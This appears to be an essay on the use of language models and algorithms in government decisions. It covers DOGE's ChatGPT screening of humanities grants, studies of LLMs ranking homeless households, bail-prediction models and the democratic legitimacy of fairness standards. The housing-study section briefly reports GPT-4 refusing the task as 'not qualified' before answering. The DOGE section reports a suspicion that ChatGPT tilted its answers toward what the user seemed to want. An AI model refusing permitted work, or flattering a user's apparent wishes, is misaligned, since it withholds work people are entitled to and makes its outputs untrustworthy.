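Fox let ChatGPT determine what counted as DEI, since he gave it no definition and there is no sign that he corrected its answers. He was still responsible for those answers, as a manager is for work delegated to an assistant.

ChatGPT may have influenced the paperwork more than the outcome. For many grants, it seems to have supplied a reason for something the officials already wanted to do. McMahon counted 1,057 grants that DOGE ended only because it had linked them to DEI, but DOGE's cancellation lists contained about 1,477, roughly 420 more. McMahon also found that DOGE cancelled grants simply because the Biden administration had awarded them, so a "No" from ChatGPT offered little protection.

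Fox also defended some of the answers as his own view. He testified that the Colfax documentary was DEI because it focused on a single race. McDonald disagreed because he associated DEI with promoting a particular social or political point of view. McMahon, citing an earlier court decision, described DEI as conveying the view that excluding historically disadvantaged groups is undesirable. A documentary about a massacre could count as DEI under Fox's definition but not McDonald's, and ChatGPT's "Yes" is no reason to prefer either definition.

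### The wording of a prompt as policy

A different question could have produced a different policy from the same model and descriptions. One of the cancelled grants would have paid to digitise African-American newspapers from Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. The table shows how the grant might be treated under three questions, of which only the first is real.

| Question | Likely answer | Consequence |
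|---|---|---|
| Does it relate at all to DEI? | Yes | Cancel |
| Is its main purpose to promote a political view about disadvantaged groups? | No | Keep |
| Does it reflect the diversity of American heritage, including minority cultures? | Yes | A reason to fund it |

The third question closely resembles the law that governs the NEH, in which Congress told the agency to support work reflecting the country's diversity, including minority and tribal cultures. The statute favoured the newspapers for the same fact that counted against them under Fox's prompt.

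The words "at all" act as a very low threshold. Any connection is enough, so an exhibition about whales can qualify because its organisers used the word "inclusive". Because ChatGPT had to answer "Yes" or "No", it also could not say that a description was too short to judge. An agency that set a numerical threshold this low might have had to defend the number, but Fox made the equivalent choice by typing a sentence. Techdirt's *Turns Out The DOGE Bros Who Killed Humanities Grants Are Kinda Sensitive* reports that nobody had told him to use a language model.

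McMahon suspected that ChatGPT gave Fox reasons to cancel grants because his repeated requests implied that he wanted them. One could easily test this speculation by submitting the same descriptions with a neutral question, or with one that asked for reasons to keep each grant. If the classifications changed, they would partly reflect what the user appeared to want.

### Ranking homeless households

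Fox's prompt was crude, so the case is weak evidence of how well a language model would apply a concept if an agency used the model carefully. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) tested models on who should get scarce housing support, a decision that caseworkers make every day.

They started from a 2022 experiment in which Kube and colleagues asked 458 members of the public to act as caseworkers in St. Louis. For each of ten pairs of households, participants gave one household a place in transitional housing, which offers long-term support, and sent the other to an emergency shelter. Some participants also saw a prediction of each household's risk of becoming homeless again within two years. Across the experiment, some participants favoured the household at higher risk (a "vulnerability" approach), and others favoured the one at lower risk (an "outcome" approach).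 Seeing the predictions strengthened people's existing tendencies and moved undecided participants towards the outcome approach.

Pokharel and colleagues gave the same ten pairs to eight language models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and repeated each question ten times. GPT-4 at first refused because it was "not qualified", so the researchers asked again until it chose. Given only the household data, the models tended to repeat their answer for a given pair but followed different approaches in different pairs, much as the human participants had. Given only the risk predictions, seven models consistently favoured the household at lower risk, and GPT-3.5 Turbo consistently favoured the one at higher risk.

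The researchers then used real questionnaires from people seeking help in St. Louis. These were confidential and could not leave the researchers' own computers, which ruled out the large commercial models. They used two small models from 2024, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek 7B, without extra training for the task. Each model was given about 97,000 pairs of families, a sample of about 40% of all possible pairs among 698 families, and chose which family in each pair should get transitional housing. A statistical method turned these choices into a full ranking and counted a win for more when the losing family had often won its other comparisons.

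The researchers used each model to produce two rankings and compared them using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. They also compared the models' rankings with two official scores that St. Louis has used to measure vulnerability.

| Households | Llama, first run against second | DeepSeek, first run against second | Either model against the official scores |
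|---|---|---|---|
| 325 single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 | −0.19 to 0.16 |
| 698 families | 0.13 | 0.28 | −0.20 to 0.22 |
| 561 young people | 0.20 | 0.03 | −0.16 to 0.07 |

A correlation of 0.25 would make a large difference to the people in the queue. Under standard statistical assumptions, a household in the top tenth of the first ranking would have about a one-in-five chance of being in the top tenth of the second, compared with one in ten if the order were random. In Llama's rankings of families, living in a car slightly lowered the estimated weight in one run and raised it in the other. Unanswered questions also influenced the results.

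These rankings fail the reliability check that Jacobs and Wallach recommend before any test of validity. Inconsistency explains some of the rankings' disagreement with the official scores, because a partly random ranking cannot closely match any other measure. As a rule of thumb, a ranking's highest possible correlation with another measure is the square root of its correlation between repeated runs. For Llama's ranking of single adults that limit is about 0.5, but the correlation with the main vulnerability score was about −0.18 in both runs, so randomness is not the whole explanation.

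Llama may have applied a different idea of priority. The prompt mentioned household need and available resources, but it did not tell the model to put the most vulnerable first. A model that favoured households likely to do well would tend to reverse an official ranking based on vulnerability. Critics also object that the official scores are biased against some groups and oversimplify people's needs.

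The official scores did not predict caseworkers' decisions well either. The researchers calculated how often a household that received intensive help ranked above one that did not, where 50% is chance. For single adults, the figure was about 69% with the main official score and 62% with Llama's rankings. For families and young people, no ranking did much better than chance. Available housing also affects who gets help, so these figures do not show which ranking was fairest.

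### Comparing a model with experts

A larger model did better in *What Would an LLM Do?* (Le Coz, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at the United Nations University. They created 40 policy dilemmas about homelessness for each of four cities, plus ten that were not tied to a place. Each dilemma had four options, such as different uses for an emergency housing fund. GPT-4.1 drafted nearly all of them, and researchers and experts reviewed them. In three cities, two experts each ranked the options in ten local dilemmas. The table shows how often their first choices matched.

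| City | GPT-4.1 and the experts | The two experts |
|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | 50% | 50% |
| Johannesburg | 55% | 50% |
| South Bend, Indiana | 50% | 20% |

GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts at least as often as they agreed with each other. Random choices would match the experts' choices 25% of the time. Each city had only ten dilemmas, so changing one answer would shift the experts' rate of agreement with each other by ten percentage points. The model did less well on full rankings in Johannesburg, where its average correlation with the experts was 0.28, compared with 0.50 among the experts.

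Similar rates of agreement can hide a difference in values. Le Coz and colleagues labelled each option with the human capabilities it would restore, using the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of freedoms that a society should protect. The experts more often chose options that helped people plan their own lives or belong to a community, while GPT-4.1 tended to choose options that protected life, health and physical safety. For people living in their cars in South Bend, GPT-4.1 recommended a supervised car park, while the expert preferred grants to help them move into stable rooms.

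The researchers also simulated three Barcelona dilemmas in which GPT-4.1 and the expert disagreed, and GPT-4.1's choices met the simulated people's needs slightly better overall. However, this result depends on another language model's assumptions about what the policies would do, because that model translated each policy into changes in the simulated people's behaviour.

### Consistency and the choice of a conception

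Much more capable models have appeared since these studies, so the results are a poor guide to how consistent or well informed today's models are. A better model could give the same answer each time, read a whole grant application and recognise that an edition of Roman laws has no obvious connection with DEI. Researchers can measure these improvements in applying a concept.

Consistent answers do not settle which conception to apply. In the earlier housing example, a model that chose household C in all of a thousand runs would be perfectly consistent, but it would be applying expected benefit as its standard instead of need or risk. Seven of the eight models in the St. Louis experiment were nearly this consistent when they were given only risk predictions. They reliably favoured lower-risk households, although American federal policy requires homelessness services to take vulnerability into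 account.

The choice of model is therefore also a policy choice. If an office had switched from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 and kept the same prompt and predictions, it would have started to favour lower-risk households over higher-risk ones. This change of policy could have happened without anyone announcing or noticing it.

An office can reduce this problem by stating the conception in the prompt, for example by telling the model to prioritize whoever would be in most danger without housing. People then set the standard, and the model interprets it. Some contested questions remain, since the model still has to decide whether a violent partner is a greater danger than an untreated illness, but the office can add instructions as such cases come up.

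Someone who agrees with Rawls that some conceptions of justice are better supported than others might hope that a very capable model could produce a new and convincing argument for putting need before benefit. That argument would give officials a reason to accept the model's answer, but they could assess the argument for themselves, and the model's consistency would not make it stronger.

### The case for asking a model

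The best reason to use a language model is that it can weigh considerations nobody thought to put into a formula. The main St. Louis score adds up points for answers to a fixed list of questions. If a man explains that he cannot use the shelter because its doors close before his night shift ends, and no question covers this, his score stays the same. A language model can take his explanation into account, as a caseworker with time to read the file would. Officials who use one also don't need to rank their aims in advance, which Lindblom thought they could not do.

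The alternatives also have faults. The South Bend experts agreed on only two of their ten first choices, and the official scores in St. Louis hardly predicted which families and young people got help. An agency can also test a model by submitting the same case a thousand times and changing only the applicant's race. It cannot test its staff this way, because a caseworker would soon notice the repetition.

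Officials could use this flexibility without letting the model choose the standard. They might ask it to rank households by need, then by risk and then by expected benefit, and to give its reasons each time. A household near the top of all three lists would be an easy case. Where the lists disagree, as they do for households A, B and C, officials would see that they had to choose between the standards. Le Coz and colleagues support a limited role like this, in which models offer suggestions and local experts supply context.

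The reasons a model gives for its answer are weaker evidence than they look. Le Coz and colleagues compared six models and found that the models' explanations for their first choices were very similar in meaning, with average similarity scores of 0.71 to 0.84, but their full rankings had correlations of only 0.31 to 0.65. An official who read only the explanations could miss that two models would put different policies first. A better test of what influenced an answer is to change one detail of the case and check whether the answer changes.

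## Applying a general rule to a particular person

A points score with no question about working hours will give the wrong result for a man whose night shift keeps him out of the shelter. Officials could add the question, but the next applicant may have a problem that nobody foresaw. Some philosophers conclude that no rule can contain everything needed to treat an individual fairly. But much of the research on official decisions supports keeping to rules, because officials who are free to depart from them often treat similar people differently.

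### Equity and the limits of rules

Aristotle argued in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that laws have to be general, but on some matters no general statement is right in every case. When a law gives the wrong result in a case its makers overlooked, he thought a judge should decide as they would have if they had known about it. He called this correction equity, and compared it to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos bent to the shape of a stone.

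In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart described a different difficulty, which he called open texture. A rule against vehicles in a park clearly covers an ordinary car, but it may be unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and they have not decided what they want in the cases they missed. Hart thought rules settle most cases and officials need discretion for the rest. Aristotle's judge may also have to depart from a rule even when its wording is clear.

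The philosopher John McDowell argued more broadly in *Virtue and Reason* (1979) that nobody can turn good moral judgement into a set of rules. However carefully someone wrote the rules, following them mechanically would eventually produce an answer that the same person could see was wrong. Jonathan Dancy's *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) offers the explanation that the same fact can count differently in different cases. Having borrowed a book is normally a reason to return it to the lender, but not if the lender stole it from a library. Similarly, money from a relative usually suggests that a benefit applicant needs less help, but it may be a reason to give her more if the relative uses it to control her.

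Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge reply in *Principled Ethics* (2006) that reasons can vary in this way and still follow principles, because a principle can include its own exceptions. The principle in the book example might need only the condition that the lender had a right to the book. Dancy would expect further exceptions, though it is hard to prove that they never run out. The dispute makes little difference to a welfare office, because its staff could not use a list of 10,000 exceptions even if the list were complete.

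### Whether a model can learn what no rule states

Even if nobody can write the rules down, a model might learn to make the same judgements from examples. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that people learn moral words from a limited number of cases and then apply them to new ones, which would be impossible if the cases had no pattern in common. A model might learn that pattern too. Someone who thinks that no finite procedure can match good judgement would disagree, because a trained model is still a finite procedure. McDowell's argument, however, concerns codes that people draw up.

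*Discretionary Trees* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2024) compared simple rules with a learned model, using records of homeless households in St. Louis from 2007 to 2014, when caseworkers had no official formula for choosing between services. The simple rules were decision trees with at most four levels of yes-or-no questions, and the learned model combined many trees. The table shows how often each method ranked a household that received a service above one that did not, where 50% is chance.

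| Service | Simple rules (average of ten runs) | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency shelter | 76% | 95% |
| Transitional housing | 87% | 94% |
| Rapid rehousing | 65% | 93% |
| Homelessness prevention | 94% | 99% |

The best simple rules failed to predict 3,065 of 12,546 decisions, almost a quarter. Caseworkers' judgement therefore followed a pattern that simple rules missed and a model could learn.

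These figures describe typical households, but equity matters most for unusual ones, and a model has few past examples of those to learn from. The model also predicts what caseworkers did, and their decisions may not have been fair. The simple rules tended to direct poorer men to transitional housing and women with urgent needs to emergency shelters. Pokharel and colleagues suggest that health problems or addiction among the men might explain this, but a critic could fairly ask for evidence.

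Some relevant facts never enter the records. A caseworker can ask the man why he could not use the shelter, but a model trained on the files cannot take his reason into account if nobody wrote it down.

### How European courts decide discrimination cases

*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) finds the same dependence on particular cases in European Union law. The law prohibits indirect discrimination, which occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Claimants must show that the rule harms the group, or is likely to, and that the harm is disproportionate compared with the rule's effect on others in a similar situation. The defendant can then try to justify the rule by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim.

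Courts settle each part of this test according to the facts:

| Question | Examples of how courts have answered |
|---|---|
| Which group is disadvantaged? | The reach of the disputed rule determines who belongs in the comparison |
| Who is in a similar situation? | Courts have had to decide whether part-time workers are comparable to full-time workers, and therapists to pharmacists |
| How big must the disadvantage be? | The rule must affect "considerably more" or "far more" of the group, with no fixed percentage |
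| Is the rule justified? | A Swedish court accepted an employer's language requirement |

David Parris's case shows how much can depend on the choice of group. His pension scheme would support a surviving civil partner only if the couple had registered before he turned 60. He had been with his partner for 30 years, but civil partnerships became legal too late for him to meet the deadline. The EU's Court of Justice considered his age and sexual orientation separately, found no discrimination on either ground, and refused to consider their combined effect. A fairness test based on that ruling would miss people disadvantaged by two characteristics together.

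Wachter and colleagues consider this flexibility intentional and valuable. Developers who build one fairness measure and one cut-off into a system take over choices that the law leaves to judges. But flexibility also lets developers pick the measure that makes their system look best. People may not suspect discrimination, because they rarely see how an algorithm treated anyone else.

As standard evidence for such cases, they propose a statistic called conditional demographic disparity. Demographic disparity is a group's share of the people refused minus its share of the people accepted. The conditional version makes the comparison separately within categories of similar applicants. In this invented example, an office handles two kinds of benefit claim:

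| | Women | Men | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing claims refused | 150 | 50 | 75% |
| Housing claims accepted | 150 | 50 | 75% |
| Disability claims refused | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| Disability claims accepted | 90 | 270 | 25% |
| All claims refused | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| All claims accepted | 240 | 320 | 43% |

The overall disparity is 24 percentage points, but within each kind of claim it is zero. Women did worse overall because they made more housing claims, which the office refused more often. Whether the office discriminated depends on why it refuses so many housing claims. If it is strict about housing claims because women make them, separating the two kinds of claim hides the discrimination. The statistic measures statistical parity within each category, and a judge must still decide which categories are legitimate and whether any remaining gap is justified.

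*Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) adds that the moral assumptions behind a comparison often go unstated in both court judgments and fairness measures. Judges can therefore make the same kind of hidden choice as developers, although a losing party can usually challenge a judge's reasoning on appeal.

Later European law has strengthened individuals' position. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. EU data protection law restricts such decisions. In a 2025 case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court held that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how an automated system used their data. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, classes systems that assess eligibility for essential public benefits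 as high-risk and requires developers to look for bias in their data. Neither the rulings nor the Act prescribes a fairness measure or sets the largest acceptable gap.

### Freedom, equality and someone to blame

Case-by-case judgement gives officials power over people. Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, argue that replacing this discretion with automated systems can make a society freer and more equal. They start from the philosopher Philip Pettit's neo-republican theory of freedom, which holds that a slave with a kind master is still unfree because the master could interfere at any time. A police officer who can search anyone on "reasonable suspicion" has a weaker form of the same power. An automated system has no will of its own, so people don't need to flatter it or worry about its mood.

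Pettit accepts official discretion if, among other conditions, people can contest decisions and the authorities punish abuse. Sparks and Jayaram reply that while an officer is searching a citizen, the citizen is still at the officer's mercy. They make a similar argument about social equality, that discretion puts officials above the people they judge.

One objection is that an automated system may carry out the will of whoever designed it. Sparks and Jayaram answer that a rule fixed in advance at least lets people plan their lives around it. They also set the conditions that the people's representatives authorise the system, that citizens can contest its decisions, and that it uses only considerations everyone could accept. Philosophers who think domination consists in unequal status raise a second objection. A system that consistently treated one caste as inferior would dominate that caste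 even if no official had any discretion.

Sparks and Jayaram are uneasy about a machine sentencing someone to prison, even if the sentence is just. People can criticise an automated decision, but they cannot meaningfully blame or resent the machine that made it. A human judge can be blamed, and this may be part of what makes judge and defendant members of the same democratic community.

Rigid human bureaucracies have the same defect. As Sparks and Jayaram point out, it makes little sense to blame a clerk whose rules left no choice. The objection therefore applies to any decision made without discretion, whether by a person or a machine. A department would not address it by hiring someone to read out a computer's answer. The department could let an official reconsider the case and change the result, but this would give officials back some of the power that automation removed.

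### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults who could not support themselves during the pandemic. It now pays R370 a month, about $23. New regulations in April 2022 made applications online-only. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) checks each applicant's bank accounts and government databases, such as tax and student aid records. The checks follow fixed rules rather than a model trained on data. If deposits in a month exceed R624, the system treats the applicant as having too much income.

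Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) links the new process to a fall in approved applications from 10.9 million in March 2022 to 5.6 million in April. Automation was probably not the only cause, because the same regulations also cut the income limit to R350. The government later raised the limit to R624.

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged the rules. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025), the High Court ruled largely in their favour. A central issue was the meaning of "income". The bank check counted every deposit, including gifts and money an applicant was holding for someone else. Judge Leonard Twala interpreted the word in light of the law's purpose and held that it means regular money from work, business or investments.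 Someone who received R700 once to buy medicine for a neighbour would fail the bank check but have no income in this sense.

The government accepted that its databases were unreliable. The claimants cited a 2021 report suggesting that the system wrongly rejected 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people. Applicants could appeal to a human tribunal but could not submit new evidence, so they had little chance of correcting a mistake. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the campaigners said at the later appeal hearing that the authorities rejected 99% of applicants' appeals. That figure could mean that the original decisions were right, but this is less convincing because applicants could not submit new evidence.

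Twala declared the online-only rule, the database and bank checks, and the ban on new evidence unconstitutional. He also ordered the government to plan increases in the grant and the income limit. He agreed that public money needs safeguards, but found that the government was using these rules and checks to save money by excluding people entitled to the grant. The government itself estimated that more than 18.3 million people qualified, but it had budgeted for 10.5 million.

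Applicants could not properly contest the system's decisions, so it failed at least one of Sparks and Jayaram's conditions. On Twala's account, it carried out officials' wish to limit spending. But he also objected to giving officials "unfettered discretion" to resolve conflicts between the database and bank checks.

A better rule could correct some of the errors. Software could look for deposits that recur over several months, which would come closer to the court's definition of income. But a bank statement still would not show whether the money belonged to someone else. Applicants would need a way to explain this, and someone would need the authority to accept their explanation.

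The High Court gave the government permission to appeal in March 2025 (Damons, 2025, *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant*). The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. The state's lawyers argued that about 15 million people were on the system and that human processing would cause "administrative paralysis" (Damons, 2026, *South Africa: Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*). The Treasury put the cost of the changes at up to R139 billion a year. The judges asked why people who could not afford a phone should have to apply online. They had not given judgment by 25 November, when *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reported that about 8 million people were receiving the grant.

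### Noise and bias in human decisions

Human decisions can be arbitrary in other ways. *Noise*, by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein (2021), defines noise as unwanted variation in judgements that should be identical. In one study it describes, 208 American federal judges proposed sentences for the same 16 invented cases. They agreed unanimously on prison in only three cases. The average sentence was seven years, and the sentences proposed by two randomly chosen judges differed by more than three and a half years on average.

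Every judge read the same cases, so the differences in their sentences cannot be explained by each defendant being unique. Even if several of the sentences were reasonable, as a defender of discretion could say, a defendant's time in prison would still depend partly on which judge was available. Algorithms can still be biased, but Sunstein argues that they avoid this problem because they always produce the same result from the same information.

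Statisticians separate the two kinds of error with a formula:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose a claimant should receive a hardship payment of £300, and three officials would award £200, £300 and £400. Their awards average £300, so their bias is zero, but their average squared error is about 6,667. A rule that always awards £340 has a squared error of 1,600 for this claimant. For an unusual claimant who should receive £600, the same rule would award £260 too little, an error of the kind Aristotle wanted judges to correct.

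The best-known comparison between judges and a model is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), which covers bail decisions for more than 550,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. New York law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would fail to return to court. The researchers trained a model to predict this from the defendant's age, current charge and record, but not race or sex.

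Nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court, so the researchers compared strict and lenient judges who handled similar cases. They took the defendants whom lenient judges had released and had the model choose which to jail, until it had jailed as many people as a stricter judge would. The model did better than the stricter judges.

In a broader simulation, the model could have reduced failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing failures to appear. These larger figures assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. The researchers found that the model could achieve gains while reducing racial disparities. Judges had released almost half of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and more than half of those released failed to appear.

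In *Algorithms, Correcting Biases* (2019), Sunstein attributes part of the gap to judges giving too much weight to the current charge, which made them too lenient with high-risk people facing minor charges and too harsh with low-risk people facing serious ones. The researchers trained a model to imitate the judges, and it made better decisions than they did. This suggests that when judges departed from their usual practice, they were often adding noise rather than responding to something important about the defendant.

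The comparison is unusually clear because the law had already specified which outcome mattered. It shows that a model can predict that outcome better than judges can, but it doesn't establish how much risk justifies detention.

### What officials do when they can override a score

Many governments let officials override a model, hoping to combine its consistency with human judgement. The results depend on who overrides it and why. In Kentucky, a 2011 law made judges consider a risk score when setting bail. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson found that judges overruled the score's recommendations more often than not, and that an initial rise in releases faded as they returned to old habits. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Alex Albright found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a recommendation of leniency for Black defendants than for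 similar white defendants.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, 2023) measured how well individual judges did when they overrode a bail algorithm. 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most of those did no better than chance. The other 10% were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm, apparently because they made better use of information it lacked. Some judges therefore seem to have good judgement about particular cases, but letting every judge override the algorithm mostly introduced mistakes.

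A screening tool used by child welfare workers in Allegheny County malfunctioned and displayed some incorrect scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found that workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. But Pokharel and colleagues describe interviews in which Allegheny workers said that pressure from their organisation sometimes led them to follow the tool against their better judgement.

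The St. Louis records also suggest that some caseworkers use discretion well. Pokharel and colleagues counted a decision as discretionary if the simple rules failed to predict it. The caseworkers, who did not see these predictions, gave 688 households transitional housing when the rules predicted an emergency shelter. The estimated fall in these households' risk of becoming homeless again was larger than for a random selection of those predicted to go to a shelter. Caseworkers sent another 749 households to a shelter when the rules predicted transitional housing, and the estimated loss to these households was no greater than would be expected from a random selection.

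Some of these decisions may have reflected a shortage of places or a more complicated rule, and the benefits are a model's estimates. Both groups were less vulnerable than the households the researchers compared them with, so the 688 places in transitional housing are easier to defend by expected benefit than by need.

An override that makes predictions less accurate can also be deliberate. Virginia introduced risk scores to help judges identify people convicted of certain crimes who could safely avoid prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found no robust evidence that the scores reduced reoffending. One reason was that judges remained lenient toward young defendants, who scored high because young people reoffend more often. Many judges consider young people less to blame for their crimes. Their leniency was a mistake if the only aim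 is to prevent reoffending, but if punishment should also reflect blame, the judges were right to consider something the score left out.

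## Who has the authority to choose the standard

Virginia's risk score measured only the chance of reoffending, but the state's judges went back to considering blame as well. People can agree that blame matters and still disagree about whether the judges, the legislature or the people who built the score should have made that choice. The same question of authority arises whenever someone chooses a target, a fairness measure or a weight.

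### The democratic objection

Democratic theory supplies an argument against leaving these choices to a model or its developers:

1. Reasonable people disagree about what fairness requires.
2. A government often has to impose one standard on all of them anyway.
3. It should choose that standard by a procedure that treats them as equals.
4. A choice by an analyst, a vendor or a model is not such a procedure.
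5. Therefore an analyst, vendor or model lacks the authority to choose the standard for everyone.

Rawls defended the first premise in *Political Liberalism* (1993) by listing the "burdens of judgement", the ordinary reasons why people who think carefully and in good faith still disagree. Evidence is complicated, people give the same considerations different weight, concepts are vague in hard cases, and experience affects people's judgements. A claimant who went without food during a fraud check and an auditor who has spent years pursuing fraud could read the same assessment of DWP's model and reach opposite conclusions, though neither is ignorant or selfish.

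Jeremy Waldron and Thomas Christiano give different reasons for the third premise. Waldron argues in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that majority voting respects people who disagree, because it gives each person's view the same weight without pretending that they agree. Christiano, in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), starts from the fact that people misjudge one another's interests and tend to favour their own. Officials can therefore believe that they are treating everyone as equals while much of the public thinks otherwise. Christiano concludes that the state must treat people as equals in a way they can all see, as it does when it gives each of them an equal vote.

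The fourth premise needs a qualification. Legislatures routinely delegate decisions to officials, and few people want a vote on every threshold. An analyst can legitimately choose a fairness measure if an elected body has given her department that task and can review and reverse the result. The objection applies when nobody with such authority chose the measure or knowingly adopted it.

The question of who has the authority to choose the standard remains even if the model's answer is correct. As the philosopher David Estlund put it in *Democratic Authority* (2008), "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A neighbour who works out exactly how much tax you ought to pay has no right to collect it.

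Raz's theory of authority makes it easier to justify deferring to a model. He held that an authority is normally legitimate if following it helps people act on the reasons that apply to them better than deciding for themselves would. A model that was reliably right about fairness might qualify, as a doctor does on the choice of medicine. But Raz made an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well, and a supporter of democracy could argue that this exception covers a society's standards of fairness. It would also be hard to tell whether a model was reliably right. Patients can judge a doctor by whether people recover, but checking a model's record on fairness would require a list of fair answers, and people dispute what belongs on it.

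### Justifying a measure to the people it affects

In *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness*, Wong applies the democratic objection to the choice of fairness measure. Following Narayanan, he observes that different measures serve different people's interests. Judges want a risk score to identify reoffenders, while defendants want protection from a mistaken high rating. Wong appeals to the "all-affected principle", under which people should have a say, directly or through representatives, in decisions that significantly affect them. He doubts that discrimination law can settle the choice, because models can disadvantage groups that no statute protects and laws change slowly.

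His proposal adapts a framework that Norman Daniels and James Sabin devised for rationing health care. A health service cannot pay for every treatment that people reasonably claim, just as a model usually cannot satisfy every fairness measure. In both cases people have no agreed principle for ranking the claims, so they need a procedure whose results the losers have reason to accept. Wong's version has four conditions:

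| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Publicity | Decision-makers publish the measure, their reasons, and a plain account of which groups gain and lose |
| Relevance | The reasons are ones that people looking for fair terms of cooperation would accept as relevant |
| Revision and appeals | People can challenge the choice, and decision-makers revise it when new evidence appears |
| Regulation | A public body enforces the other conditions |

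Amsterdam partly met Wong's conditions when it presented Smart Check to its council of benefit recipients. The council told the city to stop, but the city continued. This did not clearly violate the conditions, which require officials to hear the people affected but do not give those people a veto. Other residents also had an interest in how the city spent its welfare budget, and the council did not represent them.

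Critics of Daniels and Sabin complain that the relevance condition requires the agreement of "fair-minded" people without defining who they are. Wong considers a replacement from Gabriele Badano, under which decision-makers must choose the option that is most acceptable to the people who find it least acceptable. In the earlier example, a model wrongly flagged 40% of the innocent people in group A and 10% of those in group B. Raising group B's rate to match group A's would fail Badano's test, because no innocent person would gain from it.

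Lowering group A's rate to 10% is harder to judge. Without a better model, it would leave another 225 true cases unflagged. Under Badano's test, officials may not override an innocent person's claim by citing the system's general efficiency. But if the true cases are violent crimes, the future victims also have personal claims. Officials would then have to compare a victim's loss with that of someone wrongly flagged, and reasonable people will disagree about that too.

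In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (2018), Binns uses the idea of public reason to consider what kinds of reasons officials may give. Under this idea, developed by Rawls among others, people who exercise power should justify it by principles that all reasonable people could accept, whatever their religion or philosophy. If a department's model flags people who apply late at night, the department would have to defend both the evidential assumption that a correlation is enough to act on and the moral assumption that people may fall under suspicion for something harmless.

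Public reason would exclude some standards, such as one that favours married applicants because an official's religion approves of marriage. It probably would not settle the choice between equal false positive rates and equal false discovery rates, since a reasonable person can accept the case for either. A body with authority must still make the final choice.

### How programmers and vendors come to make policy

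People often choose a standard without noticing that they are making a choice. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Citron described a computer system that Colorado used to administer public benefits. Between 2004 and 2007, its programmers built more than 900 incorrect rules into the code. One rule denied public health insurance to patients with breast and cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that no law authorised. The programmers had mistranslated the law without meaning to change it, and the software applied their version to everyone.

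American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments before it binds the public. Citron objected that code can change a rule without either step. She wanted agencies to test their software, open it to outside scrutiny, and avoid automating policies that had not gone through the normal process. Anyone with access to Colorado's code could find its errors by comparing each written rule with the statute, but a trained model may contain no written rules to compare.

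In *Procurement as Policy* (2019), Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger describe how vendors can also end up choosing the standard. Agencies often buy models under purchasing rules designed to get good value for money. Perhaps nobody involved treats the purchase as a policy decision, but the agency still acquires the vendor's choices about what to predict, which data to use and how to balance different kinds of error. A hospital that bought the cost-based health model, for example, also acquired its definition of need. Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to identify the design choices that amount to policy, give reasons for them as they would for any other policy, and use systems that let staff question how the model works.

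### The case that delegation can be lawful

Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argue in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that existing law allows American agencies to use machine learning, even to make some decisions automatically. The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, but courts let Congress delegate decisions to an agency if the statute supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide it. Courts have accepted principles as vague as "the public interest". A model needs a more precise goal, because its developers must state its objective mathematically. Coglianese and Lehr reason that if a statute gives officials enough guidance to be lawful, officials who turn its goal into an objective function give the model less freedom than the law already gives them.

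Courts are more suspicious when Congress gives public power to private parties, who may use it for their own benefit. Coglianese and Lehr reply that a model does not raise this concern because it has no interests of its own and resembles the measuring instruments agencies already use. The constitutional right to due process does not absolutely bar the use of models either. Courts decide how much process someone is due by weighing the person's interest, the risk of a mistake and the cost of further safeguards, so an accurate model may do well under this test.

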